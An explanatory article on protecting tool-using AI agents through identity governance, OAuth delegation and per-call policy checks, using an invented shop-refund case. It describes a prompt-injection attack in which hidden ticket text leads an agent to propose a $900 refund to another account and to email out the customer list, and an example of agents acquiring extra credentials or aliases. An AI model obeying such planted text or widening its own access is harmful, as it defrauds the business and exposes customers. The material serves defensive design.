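# Layered defence for AI agents: identity governance combined with policy checks on requests, responses and tool calls

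## What an AI agent does and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. It can look up an order, issue a refund, send an email or run a program, using real credentials on real systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision". Much of what an agent reads, such as customers' messages, web pages and shared documents, comes from strangers, and the agent cannot reliably verify it.

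Layered defence places several different safeguards between the model and the systems it can act on, so that more than one must fail before serious harm occurs. The two most relevant here are identity governance and inline enforcement. Identity governance defines beforehand which agents exist, who is responsible for each one and what authority it can obtain. Inline enforcement checks individual requests while the agent works, and can block or change them before they take effect.

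### From message to reply

Take an invented case. Ana works in customer support at an online shop, and her employer lets her refund up to $200. A customer has written in about a $60 order. Ana asks the shop's agent to resolve the ticket, and the following happens:

1. The agent's software sends the model a request. It contains the shop's standing instructions, Ana's message and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
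2. The model returns text. This text is not yet an answer for Ana but a tool call, a structured request to read the ticket.
3. The software runs the call against the ticket system, using the agent's credential, and gets the ticket's text back.
4. The software adds the ticket to everything it sent before and sends the whole lot to the model again.
5. The model returns more tool calls, one to look up the order and one to refund $60. The software runs each of them and feeds the results back in the same way.
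6. The model returns ordinary prose with no tool call in it, and the software shows this to Ana as the reply.

The model never touches the payment system. It produces text that describes an action, and other software carries the action out. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) is built on this separation, in which "the model proposes" and a separate system has to decide whether the action is allowed, enforce the decision and record it. In a carelessly built agent, other software still carries out the action, but nothing checks it first.

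Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to business tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The MCP specification distinguishes the host (the application Ana uses), the client (a connector inside that application) and the server (a service that offers tools). The server supplies the list of tools, the model picks one and fills in the arguments, the client sends the call and the server runs it.

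Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces the protocol's current version, includes a sample call with the method `tools/call`, the tool name `search` and a single argument, "otters". A refund call has the same structure, with an order number and an amount as its arguments. Under this version, which PPC Land (2026) reported as final on July 28, 2026, every call over HTTP is self-contained, and its headers must name the method and the tool. An intermediary can therefore distinguish a search from a refund without reading the body, and servers reject a call whose headers and body disagree. The amount appears only in the body, so a check that must distinguish a $60 refund from a $900 one has to read it.

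Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that MCP has no built-in point where a policy is evaluated before a call runs. The protocol can grant access through the token standard OAuth, but an OAuth token determines only whether the agent may use the refund server, not which of the many possible refunds it may issue there.

### Input, output and tool call

Checks can run at three boundaries in this loop. Input checks inspect what is sent to the model before it arrives. Output checks inspect what the model returns before anyone reads it or acts on it. Tool-call checks inspect a proposed action before the outside system runs it.

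The agent's software crosses the input boundary on every pass, not just when Ana types. Her message is harmless, but the ticket comes in later as the result of a tool call, so a filter that examines only what users type would never inspect it. The other two boundaries overlap, since a tool call is also something the model has returned, but they are worth keeping separate because their checks require different information. A check on the reply to Ana might search it for other customers' addresses. A check on a refund requires the value of the order and the limit on Ana's authority, neither of which has to appear in the model's text.

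Now suppose the ticket also contains text that Ana cannot see on her screen, with an instruction to refund $900 to a different account and email the customer list to an outside address.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what a model reads that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. It works because the shop's instructions, Ana's message and the ticket all reach the model as text in the same context. Developers can train models to give the shop's instructions priority over a document's, and Surapani and colleagues accept that this lowers the rate of unauthorized proposals. They object that it doesn't eliminate them. A trained model may still propose the $900 refund if the ticket is worded cleverly enough.

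Microsoft ran 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, against an agent protected only by safety rules written in its instructions. The violation rate was 26.67%, which Microsoft describes as more than one in four of the adversarial scenarios. The test was small, and Microsoft published it while introducing its own tool for checking calls outside the model, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But even a much lower rate would be a problem for an agent that handles thousands of tickets.

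The underlying fault is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so its operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had authority from both its operators and its user, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file.

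A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on behalf of a person who lacks it. Ana's agent fits this description because the customer who wrote the ticket has no right to issue refunds, but the agent does, and the ticket influences how the agent uses that right. Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to the reference itself by having the user give the compiler a token that both identified a file and carried the user's own permission to write to it. This is harder to arrange for an agent. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so it was clear which input came from the user. In an agent, the attacker's request is mixed into other text, and by the time the model proposes a refund there may be no record of which sentence prompted it.

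### Why a valid credential is not enough

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out most of the vocabulary for this problem. Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization concerns what that party may do. A principal is an entity that can hold authority and the unit of accountability, so Ana, her employer and the agent can all be principals.

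When the $900 refund reaches the payment system, authentication correctly succeeds, because the request comes from the shop's agent and its token is genuine and unexpired. Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token shows that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation fits the task, the recipient or the time window. A permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify who may receive the email or what it may contain. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. A message planted in the inbox asks for a payment, the agent hands the job to a second agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service accepts a valid credential.

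Ana's $200 limit helps if the payment system applies it, but only because this attacker asked for more than $200. A hidden instruction to send $190 to another account would be within the limit, even though nobody at the shop would have wanted that refund either.

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles apply directly to this case. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They give the military rule of "need-to-know" as an example. Earlier in the paper, to show why users of one system need different authority, they describe an airline that lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. Ana's agent is in much the same position. It does not need the customer list to settle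 a complaint about one order, and if its credential cannot reach the list, the hidden instruction to email the list will fail whatever the model outputs.

Complete mediation requires every access to be checked. If the agent's software can also reach the payment system through an older connection that bypasses the check, the check protects very little. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. This shortcut is tempting with an agent because a task can involve dozens of calls, and it is easier to approve "refunds" once at the start than to check each one.

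Security engineers usually divide the checking between two components. NIST's *Glossary* defines a policy decision point as the component that evaluates the applicable policies to decide whether a request is allowed, and a policy enforcement point as the component that carries out that decision. In Ana's case, the enforcement point holds the refund request and passes its details to the decision point. The decision point finds that 900 exceeds the limit of 200 and returns a refusal, so the enforcement point sends the agent an error instead of forwarding the call. This split lets a company keep its rules in one place and enforce them at many points.

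### Zero trust

Companies long defended the edge of their network and trusted most of what was inside it. The Jericho Forum publicised the case against this in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the alternative. NIST, which gives this history in its 2020 publication *Zero Trust Architecture*, tells organisations to assume that an attacker is already present and to grant no trust on the basis of network location. It compares the older approach to an airport where passengers pass one checkpoint and then move freely around a boarding area in which everyone is trusted. The remedy is to make that area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to what they protect.

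An agent does most of its work after the initial identity check. Ana logged in this morning, her agent has a valid token, and everything it does in the afternoon relies on those two facts. NIST's formal definition of zero trust refers to access decisions for each request, but its tenets grant access per session, with further checks during the session where policy calls for them. That is often good enough for human users, but it looks too coarse for an agent, because the agent reads the poisoned ticket and issues the refund in the same session.

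### Layers that fail for different reasons

Defence in depth is an old military strategy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was the first to apply it to network security, according to Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, and around 2000 a Department of Defense policy directed its use across the department's systems. The NSA's short paper *Defense in Depth* assumes that even the best products have weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one. It therefore recommends putting several mechanisms between the adversary and the target, each of which must present "unique obstacles".

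That condition is easy to neglect. The paper's own example is a pair of nested firewalls, which are different obstacles only to the extent that the inner one applies finer rules. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) examines the question using results from software reliability, where engineers had run several separately written versions of the same program in the hope that they would fail independently. In experiments the versions' failures were quite strongly correlated, and Littlewood and Strigini call claims of independence "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". The combined systems were still a good deal more reliable on average than single versions, but less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest.

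For layered security, they recommend making each layer especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. Two filters that both scan tickets for suspicious wording are a poor pair, because unusual phrasing that passes one has a fair chance of passing the other. A filter works better with a refund limit, which does not depend on the ticket's wording. The limit can still fail, for example if an administrator types 2,000 instead of 200, but a cleverly worded ticket does not make that mistake more likely.

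### What each family of safeguards can know

Identity governance and inline enforcement differ in a similar way, because they act at different times and on different information.

Governance happens before Ana opens the ticket, and again when someone reviews or revokes the agent's access. Its records can show that the agent belongs to the support team, that a named manager is responsible for it, and that it may read tickets and issue refunds for employees in Ana's role. They can't be used to predict what a customer will write in a future ticket. Booth and colleagues ask the public how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but don't offer an answer themselves.

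Inline enforcement checks a tool call after the model proposes it and before the tool runs. By then the tool, amount, account and recipient are known, and a well-designed system can also pass along that the agent has just read text from a customer. But the check can compare the requested $900 with Ana's $200 limit only if records link the request to Ana and Ana to that limit. Identity governance maintains those records. NIST similarly says that a network architecture that relies on gateways to protect resources still needs an identity governance programme to function fully.

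Governance can stop the half of the attack on Ana's agent that targets the customer list by never giving the agent access to it. It cannot stop the refund half the same way, because the agent needs the refund tool to do its job, so the shop depends on checking each refund call. To catch the $190 version of the attack, that check would also have to compare the refund's destination with the account that paid for the order.

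## Agent identity and its management

The payment system has to know which agent sent a refund request before it can compare the refund with Ana's limit. An agent's identity has three parts: a unique identifier for one deployed agent; a record of its owner, configuration and permissions; and credentials the agent can use to prove that the identifier is its own. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, NIST asks organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities with their own unique identifiers" instead of letting them use somebody else's.

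*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, defines identity more broadly, as the continuing match between what an agent is declared to be and what observers see it do. That match matters, but no authority can issue it as a credential, and an agent with an accurate identifier can still behave badly.

Several other identities are in play when the refund request arrives, and software often uses one of them in the agent's place.

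| Identity | What it refers to | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person | Ana, who may refund up to $200 |
| Organisation | The body that deploys the agent and answers for it | The shop |
| Model | Trained weights | A rented model that many other companies also use |
| Agent | One deployment, with its instructions, tools and permissions | The shop's support agent |
| Workload | One running copy of a program | The process working on Ana's ticket this afternoon |
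| Shared service account or API key | Whoever holds the credential | The support agent, a nightly stock script and anyone who has copied the key |

The model's identity is of little use to the payment system. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, two deployments of the same weights share a model identity even if they behave differently. They add delegated identity to the model, agent and workload identities in the table. Delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has passed on, and any of the other three can carry it.

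A service account is a login that an organisation creates for software, and an API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. Either could belong to a single agent, but teams tend to reuse them. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement assistant whose developers, short of time, give it an existing service account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy. The assistant has also changed suppliers' bank details, and investigators have only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs to work out what happened. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

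If the agent used Ana's login, the payment records would show that Ana sent $900 to a stranger. NIST warns that shared credentials undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so they can't later deny it. Ana could truthfully deny making this payment, but the shop would have no record to support her.

### When a changed agent is still the same agent

The shop might move its support agent to a newer model in March, rewrite its instructions in April and give it a tool for issuing gift cards in May. Otsuka and colleagues observe that everything that makes up an agent at this level can change, and that nothing ties the agent to a single entity as a fingerprint ties a person to a body. NIST has not settled whether agents' identities should be fixed or last for one task, or whether to tie them to hardware, software or organisational boundaries. These are among the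 questions listed in Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the concept paper by Booth and colleagues.

Whether the agent should keep the same identifier through all three changes probably depends on what the identity is for. Keeping it makes sense for accountability, because the same manager is responsible and an investigator will want the agent's history in one place. It doesn't make sense for permissions, because whoever approved the agent in February approved a particular model with particular instructions and tools, and the gift-card tool gives the agent a new way to pay out money.

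A registry can give each agent a permanent identifier and keep its versions under it. Each version would record the model release, the tools and a hash of the instructions, a short digest that changes whenever the text does. A new version would need approval before it inherited the old permissions. A shop might approve a corrected spelling mistake automatically, but not the addition of a tool that moves money.

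This scheme misses some changes. A provider may update a hosted model without renaming it, and the shop can't hash the weights because it doesn't have them. The agent's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same, because it also depends on what the agent reads. For example, the poisoned ticket can change what the agent does without changing its model, instructions or tools.

### Registration and a named owner

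An agent's life cycle starts before it runs, when someone enters it in a registry. The organisation should not issue credentials to an unregistered agent. Booth and colleagues ask what metadata is essential for an agent's identity. For the shop's agent, a useful entry would list its current version, the systems it may access, the roles of the employees it may act for and the date of its next review.

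The entry also names an owner, whom Bradshaw calls a sponsor. Ana uses the agent but doesn't own it. The owner might be the support manager, who knows what the agent is for, approves changes to it and can order its shutdown. If the manager leaves the company, someone else has to take over the agent, or it will keep its permissions after nobody knows why it has them.

### Attestation with SPIFFE and SPIRE

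A registry entry doesn't show that the program now asking for a credential is the registered agent. Attestation supplies that evidence by having a trusted component examine the running program before anything issues a credential to it. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, the most mature option. SPIFFE is a standard for workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program instead of a person, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE issues an identity as follows:

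1. An administrator registers a name with the SPIRE server, along with the properties a process must have to receive it, such as its container image or the system account it runs under.
2. A SPIRE helper program runs on each machine. (The project calls this helper an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.) The helper proves to the server which machine it is on, for instance with a signed document from the cloud provider.
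3. The support agent's software asks the helper on its own machine for an identity. It needs no password to do so.
4. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and compares that process's properties with the registered ones.
5. If they match, the helper hands over a short-lived credential that the server has signed and that contains the registered name. This is either a certificate with a matching private key or a signed token.
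6. The software presents the credential to other services, and the helper supplies a new one before the old one expires.

Because of the third step, developers don't have to store a first secret in a configuration file, where somebody else might find it.

The guarantee is narrow, though. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". If the shop's agent loads its instructions from a database when it starts, an employee can rewrite them and SPIRE will still issue the same credential, because the container hasn't changed. The survey rates SPIFFE as ready for production but notes that it provides no authorization.

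### Short-lived credentials and tokens bound to a key

A static API key is not tied to a particular program. NIST points out that anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many access tokens have the same weakness because they are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them.

An expiry time limits the damage from a stolen credential. A thief who copies a one-hour token 50 minutes after it is issued has ten minutes to use it, while a key with no expiry date works until someone notices the theft and cancels it. NIST adds that many agents exist only briefly and that their credentials should be equally short-lived.

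Binding a token to a cryptographic key further limits what a thief can do with it. One method that NIST names is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an extension of OAuth. The agent's software generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one when it asks for a token. The issuing server puts a digest of the public key in the token. Each time the software uses the token, it also signs a short statement with the private key, giving the request's method and destination, the time and a digest of the token. The payment system verifies the signature and checks that the key behind it matches the digest in the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature without the private key.

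DPoP protects much less against a thief who controls the machine that holds the private key, because he can make that machine sign his requests. NIST says only that the method mitigates "many token theft scenarios".

In September 2026 NIST completed IR 8587, its guidelines on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse. The August post had recommended the draft version. NIST (2026) says the guidelines are meant to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

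### Review, revocation and retirement

Permissions tend to accumulate. NIST observes that broad entitlements persist even in organisations that have moved to modern authorization systems, partly because nobody removes old ones. A periodic review compares what the agent is allowed to do with what it has done. If the support agent has had access to supplier contracts for six months and never opened one, the owner can remove the access and see whether anything breaks. A new version of an agent should also prompt a review, since under a yearly schedule the gift-card tool could run for months without one.

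When an administrator disables an agent's registration, SPIRE stops renewing its credentials, but a credential already issued may work until it expires unless each service checks for cancellations. An agent that issues two refunds a minute could issue another 120 if its credential has an hour left. Shorter credential lifetimes narrow this gap, as does refusing the agent centrally at the payment system. A commenter on NIST's post from the software maker Atsign, which sells a product for this purpose, argues that revocation should also apply to data already delivered. Ordinary systems cannot recall a customer list that the agent has already sent out.

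Retirement means removing the agent's accounts from every system that has one, while keeping its record for later investigations. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) can do much of this work. It is a standard format and set of operations that a central directory uses to create, update and disable accounts in other applications, and the blog post *Who Is That Agent?* gives it the same role for agents. The ticket system can use SPIFFE to identify the program calling it, and SCIM can ensure that the program has an account there until its retirement and not afterwards. SCIM's core schema describes users and groups, however, so a company has to extend it to record an agent's owner and version.

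Credentials left behind by retired agents matter more now than when only people and simple scripts had accounts. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited authority may still find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more authority. The replacement for the old support agent could therefore find and use the old agent's forgotten key.

### NIST's argument for building on existing practice

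Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to gather views on a possible project demonstrating how identity standards apply to agents. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk by one of the concept paper's authors. Companies that sell identity products were among the respondents. SpruceID asked NIST to test and compare the security, scalability and running costs of OAuth delegation and of models in which the agent holds a credential describing what it may do. 1Password wanted authentication and authorization that adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes.

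In its August post, which drew on these comments, NIST argues that early agent projects are repeating old mistakes. It criticises shared credentials, static keys and broad access, along with two habits that are especially convenient with agents. One is running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account. A coding agent can then do whatever its developer can do, and the organisation struggles to keep a central registry. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach.

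Asking a person to approve everything an agent does can make each approval less reliable. Attackers already exploit a similar weakness by sending people login prompts until they accept one, and NIST expects that users who face constant requests from an agent will click "allow" without reading. If a reviewer approves 80 refunds in a morning, their approval of the 81st is weak evidence that they examined it.

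NIST concludes that established identity standards should be the foundation for agents too. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity infrastructure for agents can't be an extension of systems built for humans and must be designed from first principles. In a comment on NIST's post, a reader from the company Hushmesh raises a related objection that an agent inherits the trustworthiness of whoever runs its servers and keys, and that these dependencies add up when agents from several organisations work together.

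The two positions are closer than they look. Otsuka and colleagues find authentication the most mature part of the field and rate SPIFFE, which predates the current wave of agents, as available now. Their worst findings concern long chains of delegation and what an agent will do once it has access. For a company trying to give its support agent a name, an owner and a credential that expires, NIST has the better case, and nothing in the survey suggests waiting for a new architecture. However, Otsuka and colleagues fairly criticise NIST's concept paper for setting a direction without offering guidance on implementation.

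In October, NIST published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the post it had promised on the principles behind durable agent identity. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now has a summary of the comments on the concept paper, and NIST accepts new comments on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces "AI" throughout the page's own text. In *What's In A Name?*, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) traces the usage to a September executive order that told federal agencies to adopt the term. The term refers to ordinary AI agents and does not indicate their ability.

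### Thousands of short-lived sub-agents

An agent can split a task among sub-agents that each run for a few seconds. If the shop's agent creates one for each ticket in a backlog of 5,000, nobody will fill in 5,000 registry entries by hand. It is more practical to register the parent and the kind of sub-agent it may create, and to have software issue each sub-agent a short-lived credential that identifies its parent.

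Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous instances without enrolling each one. How finely it distinguishes them depends on the registration, because SPIRE gives the same name to every process that matches the same entry. SPIRE examines processes, so it can't tell the 5,000 sub-agents apart if they all run inside one process, and the agent's own software has to do it.

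Not every service may need to know which running instance of a sub-agent it is dealing with. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that a joint session at the November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished a piece of software from a running instance of it. She asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent, and thinks the answer will vary. A shop's ticket system may need only the parent agent's identity and proof that the sub-agent may read a particular ticket. An investigator who later wants to know which sub-agent read a poisoned ticket also needs to identify the instance, so the shop should record that identity even if it doesn't send it to every service.

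### Accounts and credentials that an agent acquires

An agent can gain new authority by calling a tool it is allowed to use, because the call may return an API key, a cloud server, an account or another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that permission to make the call doesn't settle whether the agent may use what it returns.

In one example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computer. The payment is correct and the provider delivers, but the purchase includes an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. In another, the policy allows one active worker, but four enrol under different aliases. A spending limit can't prevent this because the workers are free. Refunding a purchase may not remove the agent's authority either, since the provider can return the money but leave the credential active.

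The proposed remedy is to quarantine whatever the provider returns. A broker, a component between the agent and the provider, holds the new credential, checks with the provider what it allows, and compares that with the task's limits. If the credential passes, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, never the credential. The broker considers all the permissions the task has acquired, because permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, a policy might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the outside world, but not both. The broker also adds up all grants that trace back to the same controlling identity, so a new alias doesn't reset the total.

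In Zhu and Wang's tests on five kinds of resource, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test that connected MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in containers, both harmless cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. These were prepared cases, so they show that the rules work as intended but are weaker evidence of how well the rules would stop an attacker looking for a way around the broker.

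The accompanying safety proofs assume that every acquisition passes through the broker, that providers' reports are authentic and that all aliases of one party resolve to a single identity. The first assumption is hard to meet because an agent with a web browser and an email address can sign up for a free account at a service the broker has no record of. For the design to work, the shop would also have to restrict which sites the agent can reach.

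### An agent nobody registered

A registry lists only the agents that someone has entered. If the shop's systems accept only agent credentials issued through the registry, an unregistered agent with no credentials of its own can't get access. But if one of Ana's colleagues installs an agent on a laptop and logs it in as himself, the systems treat the agent as that employee.

Discovery tools search for such agents by examining accounts, keys and unusual activity. They have many identities to check. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. Replacing long-lived keys with credentials that only attested programs can obtain removes many of the ways these agents can go undetected, but it doesn't stop people from willingly sharing a login. NIST's advice for consumers applies here too: the secure way to connect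 an agent has to be the easy way, or people will keep sharing passwords.

Agents from outside the company are even harder to manage. A customer's own shopping agent might open a support ticket with a shop that has no registry entry for it and no control over how it runs. Hogan Lovells notes that NIST's proposed project excludes untrusted outside agents. In comments to NIST, reported in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, industry groups explain that bot detection exists mainly to block automation, so it can't recognise an agent that a customer has properly authorized. They call for standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the human who authorized it.

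Flanagan warns that if services can link an agent's activities to one another and to its user, they may learn about a medical condition or a secret job search from the instructions the agent carries. She points out that a service can often verify that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. The shop has good reason to know which employee its own agent is acting for, but much less reason to identify a customer whose agent is only asking where a parcel is.

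### What identity cannot establish

Suppose the shop in the $900 refund example has done everything right. The agent is in the registry and has an owner, SPIRE has attested its process within the last hour, its token is bound to a key, and the support manager reviewed its permissions last week. The deceived agent's request still passes every identity check, as it did with an ordinary token. The DPoP signature is genuine, but it covers the method and destination of the request, not the amount in its body.

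Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this kind of identity system to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. Several readers made the same complaint in comments on NIST's August post. NIST calls identity a foundation and doesn't claim that it is enough on its own.

Giving the agent its own identity makes it easier to respond after the refund. The support manager can disable this agent without stopping the nightly stock script, and investigators know whose logs to read. But the agent's identity alone isn't enough to block the refund beforehand, because its credential doesn't identify Ana or include her limit.

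## Delegation of a user's authority to an agent

The payment system can apply Ana's $200 limit only if the refund request identifies Ana as well as the agent. That requires delegation, in which one principal gives another the right to act for it within stated limits. The usual tool for this is OAuth, in which an authorization server issues access tokens that services such as the payment system accept.

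### Acting as the user, for the user or alone

An agent that impersonates Ana uses a token that names only her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes the impersonator as "indistinguishable" from the user within the rights that the token covers. The payment system applies Ana's limit and records her as the person who made the refund. The authorization server can still restrict the token to certain operations, a few minutes or a single use, so the agent doesn't have to receive all of Ana's rights. Impersonation is defensible for an old service that has accounts only for employees and that nobody can modify.

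With on-behalf-of access, the token names Ana as the user and the agent as the party acting for her. The payment system can apply both Ana's limits and the agent's, and the shop can block the agent without blocking Ana. Most work an agent does at a particular person's request should use this arrangement.

An agent can also act on its own authority, with a token that identifies only the agent. This suits jobs that no user requested, such as a nightly search for refunds that failed to go through. It is a poor fit for Ana's ticket. Suppose the shop lets the agent refund up to $500 because it also works for supervisors. If the payment system receives only the agent's identity, Ana can have the agent issue a $400 refund that she couldn't issue herself. The agent is again a confused deputy, even though no attacker planted anything.

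On-behalf-of access takes more work to set up than the alternatives. Otsuka and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes a person is present to give consent and one program calls one service directly. An agent may work long after the person has left, and it calls several services in a row. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged tend to let the agent replay the user's token or give it a broad API key.

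### Token exchange

An agent can obtain an on-behalf-of token through the standard by Jones and colleagues, also known as RFC 8693. Ana has signed in, so the agent's software holds a token for her, and it has another for itself. It sends both to the authorization server in a request with these fields:

| Field | Required? | Content in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Yes | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
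| `subject_token` | Yes | Ana's token, since the request is on her behalf |
| `subject_token_type` | Yes | The kind of token Ana's is |
| `actor_token` | No | The agent's token |
| `actor_token_type` | Only with an `actor_token` | The kind of token the agent's is |
| `audience` or `resource` | No | The payment system, by name or by address |
| `scope` | No | The permission wanted, here `refunds:create` |
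| `requested_token_type` | No | The kind of token wanted in return |

The software should also authenticate itself. If the server skips that step, anyone who steals Ana's token can trade it for others.

The authorization server validates both tokens. Ana's token may contain a `may_act` claim naming a party allowed to act for her, and the server can check that the agent is that party. If the request meets the server's policy, the server returns the new token in `access_token`. It adds `issued_token_type` for the kind of token, `token_type` for how to present it and, normally, `expires_in` for its lifetime in seconds. It must also return `scope` if the granted scope differs from the one requested. It usually leaves out a `refresh_token`, which would let the agent renew its access after Ana's own token had expired.

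Decoded, the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "exp": 1796396400,
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The shop's login service issued the token (`iss`), and only the payment system should accept it (`aud`). It expires at 3 p.m. UTC on December 4, 2026, stored as seconds since the start of 1970 (`exp`). Ana is the subject (`sub`), and the support agent is the current actor (`act`). If the software had left out the optional `actor_token`, the server could have issued only an impersonation token, which would be the same except that it would lack the `act` line.

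If the support agent passes the job to a sub-agent, another token exchange can name the sub-agent in `act` and nest the support agent inside it. The nested names form a history of the delegation, but under the standard they are "informational only". The payment system must base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor, so it can't, for example, refuse a refund because a web-browsing agent handled the request two steps earlier.

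The standard also leaves it to the authorization server whether each new token is narrower than the last. Otsuka and colleagues add that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes across hops, so software can't detect a hop that widens them. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and cancelling Ana's token doesn't cancel the agent's unless the shop has built that in.

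The names in a token can be ambiguous. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's draft for a standard, McGuinness (2026) observes that deployments represent actors inconsistently and rely on proprietary conventions. The draft separates the registered application (`client_id`), the principal who authorized the action (`sub`) and the actor carrying it out (`act.sub`).

### Amounts and payees

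The scope `refunds:create` has no room for an amount. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), give the example of a permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, which scopes can't express well. Their standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which holds a list of structured objects. For Ana's ticket, which concerns order 4471, the list could contain this one:

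```json
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "order-4471",
  "maxAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "60.00" },
  "destination": "original-payment-method"
}
```

The `type` field is required and determines which other fields the object may contain. The standard defines `actions`, `identifier`, `locations`, `datatypes` and `privileges` for general use. The shop itself would define the last two fields in the object above. An authorization server must reject any type or field it doesn't recognise, so a misspelt `maxAmount` produces an error rather than an unlimited refund.

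A single object covers every combination of the values it lists. If it lists read and write for contacts and photos, it covers all four combinations, so a program that should only read contacts and only write photos has to send two objects.

Attenuation is harder to automate with these objects than with a single number. Lodderstedt and colleagues state that no standard method exists for comparing two arbitrary requests, because each service defines its own fields. Permission to write may include permission to read in one system but not in another. The shop would have to write its own comparison for refunds, including a rule for whether an object with no `destination` permits every destination or none. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by a bank employee, addresses a smaller problem. It would let a program look up which details a service expects and receive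 a standard error when it has supplied too few.

### MCP's rules since July 2026

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's July revision, recommends that implementations that support authorization over HTTP follow a set of OAuth rules. A server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment.

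The client must name the intended MCP server whenever it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens that the authorization server issued for any other recipient. The server also may not forward the client's token to another service, a rule that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) repeats for servers that call outside systems. If the shop's refund server calls a bank, it needs a separate token for the bank. Token exchange is a natural way to get one. In the main example in RFC 8693, a service exchanges the token it received for one that is valid for one minute at a backend service. However, MCP's list of supporting standards includes neither token exchange nor rich authorization requests, so a company that wants either has to arrange it separately.

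When an agent's token is valid but too narrow, MCP provides a step-up procedure:

1. The agent calls the refund tool with a token whose only scope is `orders:read`.
2. The server should answer with HTTP status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and all the scopes that this call needs.
3. The client adds those scopes to the ones it requested before and asks for a new token. Ana may have to approve the request.
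4. The client repeats the call, and gives up if it still fails after a few attempts.

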